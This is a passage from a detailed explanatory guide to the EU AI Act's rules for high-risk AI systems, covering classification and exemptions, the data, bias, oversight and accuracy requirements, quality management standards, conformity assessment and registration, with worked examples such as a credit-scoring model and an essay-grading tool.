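| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company from its balance sheet |
| Law enforcement | Assessing a suspect's risk of reoffending, where the ban on crime prediction doesn't apply | Detecting money laundering at an accounting firm that has its own legal duty to look for it |
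| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge apply the law to the facts of a case | Removing names from court judgments before publication |

The accounting firm's system is not high-risk because the firm is acting on its own behalf. If the police outsourced the same work to the firm, it would be acting on their behalf and its system could be high-risk.

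A provider can't avoid the list by splitting a system into modules. The European Commission assesses modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that coordinate their actions. The Commission also reviews the list every year and may add uses through secondary legislation, under conditions the Act sets.

### The four exemptions

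Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed purpose but too little influence on the outcome. The exemption doesn't apply to systems classified through the product route. A system has to meet only one of four conditions, and the European Commission doesn't ask for separate proof that its risk is low. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret each condition narrowly, because the exemptions remove protections for fundamental rights.

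A system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task. In a visa office, for example, it may turn scanned files into text, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it also labels documents as useful or less useful, because that is a judgement about the evidence and affects what the official reads.

The exemption for improving a completed human activity covers software that polishes a finished text or flags contradictions in it. The software must not propose a materially different result, and its changes must not affect anyone's rights or economic position.

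A system may also look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from those patterns. The Act's recitals give the example of software that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The teacher must have finished grading before the software runs, and a mark may change only after proper human review. To make that review possible, the Commission expects the software to provide information about each discrepancy it flags. This condition allows AI a larger role than the others do, because the comparison can lead someone to reverse a decision.

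Finally, a system may be exempt because it does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim is exempt because it offers only general information. If it recommends whether to grant the claim, it isn't exempt, even when an official makes the final decision.

These exemptions don't apply to a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their work, health, reliability or behaviour. Software that audits an employer's past hiring decisions for bias can be exempt if the records are anonymous, but it is high-risk if it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them.

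The profiling rule applies only to systems with a listed purpose. A music service that profiles its listeners has no such purpose, so it isn't high-risk and needs no exemption.

### A tool that ranks applicants and one that reformats CVs

Suppose the Dublin company's CV-sorting tool scores each of the Lyon retailer's applicants out of 100 and shows the manager the ten highest scorers. The company would classify the tool as follows.

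1. The tool is an AI system, and it doesn't do anything that Article 5 bans.
2. No product safety law in Annex I covers recruitment software, so the product route doesn't apply.
3. Annex III lists AI systems for recruitment, in particular those that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. That is what the company sells the tool for.
4. The tool doesn't meet any of the four conditions for an exemption. A score is an evaluation of an individual case, so the task is neither narrowly procedural nor preparatory. Nobody has assessed the applicants before the tool runs, so it can't be improving or checking a completed human assessment.
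5. The tool also profiles the applicants, because it uses their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. This alone would rule out an exemption.

The tool is therefore high-risk, even if the manager reads every CV and can overrule the ranking. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the category.

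Suppose the company instead sells a simpler tool that only puts every CV into the same layout. The first two steps give the same result. In the third, the tool arguably still analyses job applications, so the company should assume the list covers it. But the Commission accepts that converting file formats, or sorting degrees into standard categories without weighing them, can be a preparatory task. The tool doesn't evaluate applicants, so it doesn't profile them. The company can claim the exemption if it documents its reasoning and registers the tool in an EU database.

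Adding a "match" percentage next to each name would make the tool high-risk. A feature that leaves out jobs it classifies as irrelevant would probably do the same, since it determines what is useful to the recruiter. If the company sold the layout tool and a scoring tool as separate modules that work together, the Commission would classify them as one high-risk system.

Search functions are harder to classify. The Commission's draft exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database recruiters can search, but treats a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and it produces a shortlist from CV databases and social media. A good search function in the exempt database could do much the same. The draft is also unclear about why the database is exempt, because it describes the task as narrow and procedural but cites the provision on preparatory tasks.

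### How often the answer is unclear

In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies use. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. These figures are weak evidence about the present situation because appliedAI worked from drafts of the law, before lawmakers had settled the exemptions or the Commission had published any examples.

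The examples settle many cases, including some that look very similar. The European Commission exempts software that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description, but software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because its choice can determine who gets the job. A system that shows a vacancy only to users of a certain age and background is high-risk because other people never learn about the job, while one that places the same advertisement on a nursing website is not, because any visitor can see it. A gig-work platform's AI is not high-risk if it assigns jobs by availability and location, but it is if it uses customer ratings or response times.

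The rules on credit scoring remain confusing for the self-employed. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, so AI systems that score their credit are high-risk. Yet it also says that a system doesn't evaluate a natural person if it scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A plumber who trades under her own name is usually liable for the business's debts, so it is hard to see how a lender could score the business without also scoring her.

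A company may classify its system differently from the draft guidelines, but it should have its reasons in writing, because Secure Privacy expects national authorities to take the guidelines as their starting point.

### Providers classify their own systems

No authority approves a classification before a system goes on sale, even though the provider has a financial interest in claiming an exemption. An exemption frees both the provider and its customers from the high-risk duties.

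The Act checks claims of exemption mainly by requiring the provider to write an assessment before selling the system. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's purpose, explain why the system is on the high-risk list, name the exemption condition it meets and explain why it doesn't profile anyone. A market surveillance authority can request the assessment at any time, examine the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

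This is a reasonable check on false claims to an exemption. The provider has committed in writing to facts that an inspector can test, and the profiling rule makes many false claims easy to refute. An inspector who can show that a recruitment tool evaluates applicants, for example, doesn't have to measure how far the tool influenced each decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the exemptions offer "limited relief", which also suggests that employers have little room to abuse them.

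An authority still has to ask for the provider's file to check whether an exemption applies. Authorities and customers can see in the register which systems a provider claims are exempt, and under which condition. But since the 2026 amendment, providers no longer have to summarise their grounds in the entry, so an outsider can't see why a provider thinks the condition applies.

A more serious weakness is that the documentation duty covers only providers that accept their system has a listed purpose. A provider that decides its product isn't on the list has nothing to document under Article 6 and nothing to register. It might, for example, call a tool for scoring job applicants "team analytics". An authority could still examine and reclassify the product, but would first have to learn of it from a complaint, a customer or its own market checks.

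## Meeting the requirements for a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must meet the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and set up a quality management system under Article 17. These rules apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027.

Suppose a software firm in Porto with 60 employees has trained a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. It sells the model to banks, whose loan officers see a score from 0 to 100 and a recommendation to approve or refuse. Annex III lists systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except systems that detect financial fraud. The firm is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and each bank is a deployer.

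| Requirement | On paper | In the product | How a failure might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The risks, the measures against them and the reasons for accepting what remains | Design changes and controls that reduce the risks | Banks use the score to choose tenants, and the firm never considered this |
| Data (Article 10) | Where the data came from, how the firm prepared them and which biases it looked for | Data that suit the people whom banks will score | The model refuses reliable applicants from one group more often |
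| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A complete file before sale, which the firm keeps up to date | Version numbers that connect each release to its file | The bank runs version 4 and the file describes version 2 |
| Logging (Article 12) | A description of what the system records | Automatic logs | Nobody can reconstruct a refusal from last March |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Accuracy, known limits and how to read the output | Output that a loan officer can interpret | Officers take a score of 60 for a 60% chance of repayment, which it isn't |
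| Human oversight (Article 14) | The oversight measures and who carries them out | Ways to question, override and stop the system | Officers accept recommendations that are plainly wrong |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The accuracy the firm declares and how it measured it | Fallbacks and protection against tampering | An empty data field raises an applicant's score |

### Managing the risks

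Risk management comes first because its results shape the other work. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, describes a process that continues for the system's whole life. The firm identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, takes measures against them, and revises its assessment and measures as data come in from use. It has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For the Porto firm, the obvious risks are that the model refuses loans to people who would have repaid them and approves loans that ruin people who can't repay.

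The firm must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. Next, it must add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and finally it must give the banks information and training. If the model lowers people's scores because they moved house recently, the firm should try to retrain it before relying on a warning in the manual.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so the provider doesn't have to address wider problems such as unemployment. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't define an acceptable level. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand, so the provider isn't allowed to decide what counts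 as good enough after seeing the results.

### Data that are "free of errors"

Engineers object that no large data set is free of errors. Credit records mix up people with the same name, lenders define default differently, and a loan that a bank has marked as unpaid may be in dispute.

Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant, to represent the people concerned well enough for the system's purpose and to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked that qualification, and the short, non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page still omits it, which may be one reason why some people still object that the article demands perfect data.

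The objection is still partly right, because "the best extent possible" sets no clear limit on how much the firm must check. It could in theory check all 400,000 loan records by hand, but it would be more sensible to compare 500 random records with the banks' own files. If 15 are wrong, the error rate is about 3%. The firm can then look for a cause it can fix, such as software that merges people with the same name, and record what it couldn't correct. It should also check whether the errors mostly affect one group, since a rate of 3% overall may be 10% for people with common surnames.

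Missing data may be a bigger problem than wrong data. Only people who received a loan have a repayment record, so the data contain nothing about whether refused applicants would have repaid. Article 10 requires the provider to identify shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system is used, so the firm can't assume that a model trained on Portuguese borrowers will work in Poland.

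### A bias check on two groups

Under Article 10, the provider must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those it finds. The Porto firm tests its model on 2,000 past borrowers whom it kept out of the training data. Their loans have ended, so the firm knows who repaid.

| | Men | Women |
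|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Borrowers the model would approve | 700 (70%) | 560 (56%) |
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 800 |
| Of those who repaid, the model would approve | 640 (80%) | 520 (65%) |
| Of those who defaulted, the model would approve | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The approval rates differ by 14 percentage points. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,000 people in each group the standard error of the difference is only about two points. With 50 in each group it would be nearly ten points, and the same gap could plausibly be due to chance. Repayment rates don't explain the gap either, because men and women repaid equally often. Yet the model would refuse 280 women who repaid and only 160 men who did. The firm now has to find out why. The model may, for example, penalise career breaks.

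The Act doesn't say how small the gap has to become, and it is hard to see how it could. Suppose the pass mark were equal approval rates, and 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay. A perfect model, which approves exactly those who will repay, would approve 80% and 60% and fail. A model could pass only by refusing reliable people in one group or lending to future defaulters in the other. A pass mark based on error rates would avoid this, but when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Whether a gap is unlawful also depends on discrimination law, which may take the lender's reasons into account.

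The drawback is that a provider can choose the measure that makes its model look best. The duty to define metrics in advance limits this. The firm might decide, before testing, that approval rates among people who repay may differ by at most five points. The model above would fail by ten points. An inspector could still argue that five points was too generous, but would have the firm's written reason to respond to.

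### Using sensitive data to find bias

The firm could run this check because EU data protection law doesn't treat a person's sex as a special category of personal data. The law generally prohibits processing special categories, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. This makes it hard for a developer to check whether a model treats Roma applicants unfairly, since the developer isn't supposed to know who is Roma.

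Article 4a, which the European Union inserted in its 2026 amendment, makes an exception. A provider of a high-risk system may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with appropriate safeguards and on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
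- Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents that access strictly.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's processing records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The 2024 Act had a similar exception in Article 10, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models. These added groups may use the exception on the same conditions and for biases with the same kinds of serious effect, but the article doesn't require them to look for bias. The exception already applies, so the Porto firm can begin testing well before December 2027.

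The ban on sharing is awkward for a firm that sells to banks, because the banks have the customers who would provide the data. If a bank collects data on ethnic origin under Article 4a, it apparently can't share them with the firm. The bank may have to run the test itself and send the firm only the totals.

### Documents, logs and instructions

An authority judges the system from its technical documentation. Annex IV, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original Act, sets the minimum content. The Porto firm has to describe how it built the model, what the model optimises, where the data came from, which trade-offs the firm made and why its performance metrics are appropriate. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

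Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the provider and the deployer can spot risks and monitor how the system works. The Act prescribes specific entries only for remote biometric identification. For a credit model, a sensible log would contain the time, the model version, the input data, the score and what the loan officer then did. Without the version number, the bank can't tell whether a refusal came from the current model or one the firm has since corrected. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

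The instructions for use are the part that banks will read. Article 13 requires them to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. If the firm has tested the system on hardly any self-employed applicants, it should say so here. A bank that lends mainly to tradespeople may then decide not to buy the system.

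### Whether a loan officer can catch a bad score

Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

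- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system safely.

One loan officer is enough for this. Under the Act, only remote biometric identification requires confirmation by two people, with exceptions for police and border work.

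Critics doubt that this kind of oversight works, and some evidence supports them. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants followed a discriminatory system's advice as readily as a fair one's. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

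An experiment has lower stakes than a real loan decision, and discrimination is about the hardest error for an individual reviewer to catch. An officer who reviews one refused woman at a time can't see that the model approves 80% of reliable men and 65% of reliable women, because that pattern only shows up in a table like the one above. Officers are more likely to catch errors in individual cases, such as a nurse on a permanent contract whom the model has recorded as unemployed. It would be a mistake to rely on human oversight under Article 14 for problems that only the checks under Articles 9 and 10 can find.

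Under the Act, human oversight must "aim to prevent or minimise" risks, and the provider must make that oversight possible. One missed error therefore doesn't prove a breach. But a provider that gives officers only a score and an "approve" button has hardly enabled them to interpret the system's output. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's online forum Futurium, argues that an approval step doesn't demonstrate effective oversight. It suggests asking whether an organisation could show, six months later, what the reviewer saw and which model version produced the recommendation.

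Even good records may not show whether officers are really checking the recommendations. If they accept 998 of 1,000, either the model is excellent or nobody is really checking. The firm could find out by planting 40 wrong scores among the cases in a trial and counting how many the officers override. The Act doesn't require this test, but it would give the firm much better evidence than a signature in a log. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a practical guide to the article, *Human oversight guideline*.

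### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 does not set an accuracy figure, and the test results above show why a single figure could mislead. The firm's model makes the right decision for 1,460 of the 2,000 borrowers, or 73%. A model that approved everyone would be right 80% of the time, because 80% repaid, but it would lend to all 400 defaulters, while the firm's model lends to only 100. A default can cost a bank far more than it earns from a good loan, so the less accurate model may well be the better one. The firm has to declare its accuracy metrics in the instructions, and a careful bank should look at both how many defaulters the model approves and how many good borrowers it rejects.

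Robustness means that the system copes with faults and unexpected conditions. Suppose a credit bureau's data feed fails and the model reads the missing debts as zero. Applicants with heavy debts would get high scores. A fail-safe would stop the scoring and send those cases to a person. Systems that keep learning after sale carry an extra risk, because their outputs can shape their future training data. If a model wrongly refuses loans to a group, it gets no repayment data from that group that could correct the error. The provider must eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

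The cybersecurity requirements cover ordinary break-ins and attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or working out which inputs produce a high score. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Act has stated that a system counts as meeting these requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained that rule, so this addition mainly makes it easier to find.

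### The quality management system and EN 18286

Article 17 requires the firm to have a quality system, with written policies and procedures, so that it meets all seven requirements every time. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists 13 elements, including a compliance strategy, design controls, testing, data management, risk management, record-keeping and a framework that makes named managers and staff accountable. In its guide *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS expects authorities to turn first to the quality system's records when questions arise.

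A bank that develops its own credit model is the provider, but following the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as most of its quality management system. It has to add only risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Porto firm sells software and isn't a financial institution, so it needs the whole system.

A provider can follow EN 18286:2026, the harmonised standard on quality management, which has applied since 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as compliance with the rules that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ordinary quality standards also include what customers expect. The final wording may differ in places.

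Under the draft, the firm would have to turn legal duties into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous, testable and free of conflict. For example, "Approval rates among people who repay must differ by at most five points" would be acceptable, but "The model must be fair" would not. Test plans would need reproducible conditions and limits for accepting the results. The firm would also have to make a specific role responsible for risk management, set criteria for choosing suppliers, check what they deliver and be able to trace each version of the model to the banks that received it.

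If a model continues to learn, the firm can describe and test expected changes in advance. For each planned update, the firm would document the data, test methods and acceptable limits. It would also document the combined effect of several updates.

The draft is less strict about consulting the people a system affects. Providers "should consider" consultation on fundamental rights, which in a standard is a recommendation, so a firm could follow every mandatory clause without consulting any borrowers.

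EN 18286 covers only some of the requirements for a high-risk system. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, overstates the standard's effect by saying it "changes everything". An annex to the draft matches its clauses to Article 17, to the duty to monitor a system after sale and to the basic duty to draw up technical documentation. The standard covers the risk management element only if the firm's risk management already complies with Article 9. It therefore can't give the firm a presumption that its data are good enough or that loan officers can oversee the model. Separate standards are to deal with risk, data, bias, oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

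Some firms already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the Act, so it isn't one of the harmonised standards. The work behind the certificate still helps, because the draft standard prEN 18286 has a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. CMS concludes that most organisations can adapt what they have.

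### Relief for smaller firms

The 2026 amendment extended several concessions that depend on a company's size. A small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 employees and has turnover or assets below a set limit. A small mid-cap is too large for that category but has fewer than 750 employees.

Both may fill in a simplified form for the technical documentation, which any outside assessor must accept. For both, the quality management system should also be proportionate to the provider's size. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises may also comply with some elements of that system in a simplified way, which the 2024 Act allowed only for microenterprises. If a larger software company held 30% of the Porto firm's shares, for example, the firm would normally have a partner enterprise and would not qualify.

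The relief concerns paperwork and organisation. A firm with 60 employees has to meet the same requirements on data, oversight and accuracy as a firm with 60,000. This is reasonable, since wrongly refusing someone a loan does them the same harm whatever the size of the firm. The Commission has to supply the form and the guidelines on simplified quality management, but the amendment sets no deadline for either.

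### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the additional cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. A firm cannot easily apply this range to its own case without knowing the assumptions behind the estimate, especially whether it includes the quality management system.

In 2021 the think tank CEPS, working with other consultants for the Commission, estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 a year for a model that had cost €170,000 to develop. This assumed that the provider was not already doing any of the required work. A company without a quality management system would pay a further €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. CEPS worked from the draft law, so its figures don't reflect the final text or the relief of 2026.

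On those figures, a firm with ten high-risk products would spend at least €19,300 per product on setting up the quality system, while the Porto firm, with one product, would spend at least €193,000. If the estimates are even roughly right, the simplified quality system is worth much more to a small provider than the shorter documentation form, so the missing guidelines on the simplified system are the ones to press the Commission for.

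## Conformity assessment and registration

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, a provider has to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out three routes. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Makers of regulated products such as toys and medical devices follow the procedure in the safety law for those products, with the AI Act's requirements added.

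The provider can rarely choose its route, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as exam grading, hiring and credit scoring | Internal control | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
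| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider has applied only part of them | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Biometric system under Annex VII for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | Annex VII | The market surveillance authority, acting as a notified body |
| Toy, lift, medical device or other product under Section A of Annex I, even if it also has a listed use | The procedure in the product's safety law | Usually a notified body under that law |
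| Car, aircraft, machine or other product under Section B | The sector's own rules, outside Article 43 | Depends on the sector |

Biometric systems here include remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt when standards are late or inadequate.

### An exam-grading tool under internal control

A company in Kraków wants to sell software that grades history essays in secondary schools. Scoring exams is a listed high-risk use, so the company has to assess its conformity through internal control. It may pay a consultant to review its work, but it can't get a certificate under the Act from a notified body.

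1. The company checks its quality management system against Article 17. It discovers that nobody is responsible for schools' complaints about wrong grades, and gives a manager that job.
2. It uses the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets each requirement. The tool's grades are within one mark of the teachers' grades for 92% of the test essays, but hardly any of those essays are by pupils who are still learning Polish. On 600 essays by such pupils the figure is 78%, so the company improves the model before going further.
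3. It compares the documentation with the way its developers built the tool and with its plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The file describes 40,000 training essays, but the developers later added 5,000 more. The company corrects the file and repeats its tests.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool.

The first school can now buy the tool, although nobody outside the company was required to check it. Annex VI doesn't require a written report of the assessment, but the company would be wise to write one because an inspector may later compare the documentation with the product.

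This tool follows the same conformity assessment route whether or not a standard exists. Without one, the company has to decide for itself whether, for example, 92% accuracy is enough.

### A face recognition system with and without standards

A company in Brno sells cameras and software that football clubs use to recognise people they have banned from their stadiums. The police don't use the system, so the ban on live identification doesn't apply.

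If the Official Journal lists standards for all the requirements and the company applies them in full, it can choose internal control and follow the same steps as the essay grader's provider. It might still prefer a notified body, because a certificate could reassure clubs that worry about lawsuits.

Without those standards, and without common specifications to replace them, the company loses the option of assessing itself. It also loses it by applying only part of a standard. If the Official Journal has listed a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part. The October 2026 standard on quality management doesn't cover matters such as data and human oversight, so with that standard alone the company would need a notified body. The assessment would then work like this:

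1. The company applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another one. It can't ask several assessors at once and keep the most favourable answer.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision.
3. It then examines the technical documentation. Where necessary it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, and it may demand more evidence. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it has to carry out its own. It may inspect the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.
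4. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate for at most four years, which it can extend after a reassessment. Otherwise it refuses and explains why. If the training data are the problem, the company has to retrain the model before it applies again.
5. The notified body audits the company periodically and may test the system again. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements, and the company can appeal.

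If the company adapted the software so that police could search recorded footage, the market surveillance authority would assess it instead of the notified body. This keeps sensitive police systems away from private assessors. But the authority also supervises the system after certifying it, so it may be reluctant to find a fault that it missed.

### Products with their own procedures

A missing standard can also force a manufacturer to use an outside assessor, because the option to go without one depends on standards or common specifications for the AI Act's requirements as well as on product standards. A toymaker that follows every toy standard may still need a notified body because the standard on AI training data is missing.

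The procedures vary widely. EU product laws mostly build them from eight standard modules, labelled A to H, and their variants. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps these modules to the products that the AI Act covers. Its authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors. They found that Annex VII largely matches module H1, which few of the product laws use. Many of the other modules do not include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, so an assessor could approve a product without looking at how its maker tests and updates the AI.

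Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, and the amendment published a week later largely closed this gap. Article 43 now requires an assessment of the quality management system for these products as well, followed by periodic audits. Annex VII gives both tasks to a notified body, but the amendment also confirms that some manufacturers don't have to use one, and it is unclear who would then assess their quality management systems.

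Jacobs and colleagues also criticize the product route for relying on each safety law to determine which products need an outside assessment, even though adding AI may make a product more dangerous. The amendment doesn't address this criticism. Their example is custom-made medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Its errors could kill a patient, but the law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the software isn't high-risk under the product route.

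### How many notified bodies there are

Only notified bodies may carry out these outside assessments, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page. A national authority has to verify that an assessor is competent, designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states. Accreditation can help an assessor prove its competence, but it isn't the same as designation. The testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. That announcement alone doesn't establish that DEKRA may issue certificates.

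It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act, but the number is probably small. In 2025 the European Commission cited delays in designating assessors as one problem in applying the Act, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. The Commission has to publish a list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out, and a provider should check it before signing a contract.

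The European Union's 2026 amendment is meant to speed up designation. An assessor can submit a single application under the AI Act and a product safety law and go through one joint review, if the product law offers such a procedure. An assessor that works under several product laws needs only one designation under the AI Act. The amendment also adds a list of codes that define what each assessor may assess. The stadium system would presumably need an assessor with the codes for remote biometric identification and for AI that processes images and video. There are separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including AI agents.

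Assessors already designated under a product law may temporarily check compliance with the AI Act's requirements too, as long as an authority has reviewed their independence and competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment's article sets no end date for this power, only the application deadline, while recital 18 describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026.

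This difference matters because the high-risk rules for products apply only from 2 August 2028. Under the recital's version, the power would end about six months before then and would help only manufacturers that want an early assessment. An assessor that applied in time could arguably continue under the article's wording while it waits for a decision. That reading makes more sense of the provision, and recitals can't override an article, but manufacturers would be safer with an assessor that already has its new designation.

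The AI Office supervises systems that include many built by a company on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. This will mostly concern biometric systems, because providers assess other listed uses themselves. The provider pays the notified body directly but apparently no longer chooses it, which removes one reason for the assessor to be lenient.

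A market surveillance authority may allow a system onto its national market before the conformity assessment is complete only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. A delay because assessors are busy does not qualify. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the requirements before allowing it. In urgent cases, police may start using a system and request permission afterwards, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Products under Section A have only the exceptions in their own safety laws.

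### The declaration, the CE mark and the database

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system, names any standards and notified body involved, and states that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for compliance, even if a notified body has issued a certificate. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years. If other EU laws also require a declaration for the product, a single declaration covers them all.

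The CE mark must be visible, legible and permanent. Software can carry a digital mark if users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The essay grader's mark has no number, so a school can tell that the company assessed the tool itself. Many buyers won't know this and may mistake the mark for official approval.

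Article 49 requires providers of systems for listed uses to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before sale. Systems that are high-risk only through the product route are exempt. The entry for the essay grader would contain the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. Public authorities that use listed systems must also register their use.

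The public can't see every entry. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally, and systems for police, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Those restricted entries also leave out the description of the system's data and logic. Withholding details that would help suspects evade the police is defensible, but outsiders can't see even the names of the systems.

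A provider that relies on an exemption under Article 6(3) also has to register. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty, but according to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal and agreed on a simpler entry instead. The amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider still gives its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the exemption condition it relies on. Keeping the register was more important than simplifying the entry, because without an entry a journalist or a rejected applicant might never learn that a company had claimed an exemption. The shorter form saves little work, because the written assessment is still compulsory.

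### When a change requires a new assessment

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its current user will go on using it. Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For the essay grader, the rule might work out as follows:

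| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The company redesigns the menus without affecting how teachers oversee the tool | No |
| The tool learns from teachers' corrections, within limits that the company assessed and documented before sale | No |
| The tool's accuracy falls below those limits as it learns | Probably, because the company didn't plan for this and it affects compliance |
| The company adds a feature that detects cheating during exams | Yes, because the tool has a new purpose |

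For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will remain compliant throughout those changes, so a vague description doesn't give it unlimited freedom. If it allows accuracy to vary between 85% and 95%, for example, it must be able to show that the system complies at 85%.

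Under internal control, the provider decides whether a modification is substantial. A provider with an Annex VII certificate must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. A separate rule on significant design changes applies to systems that were on sale before the high-risk rules began.

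### Why most providers assess themselves

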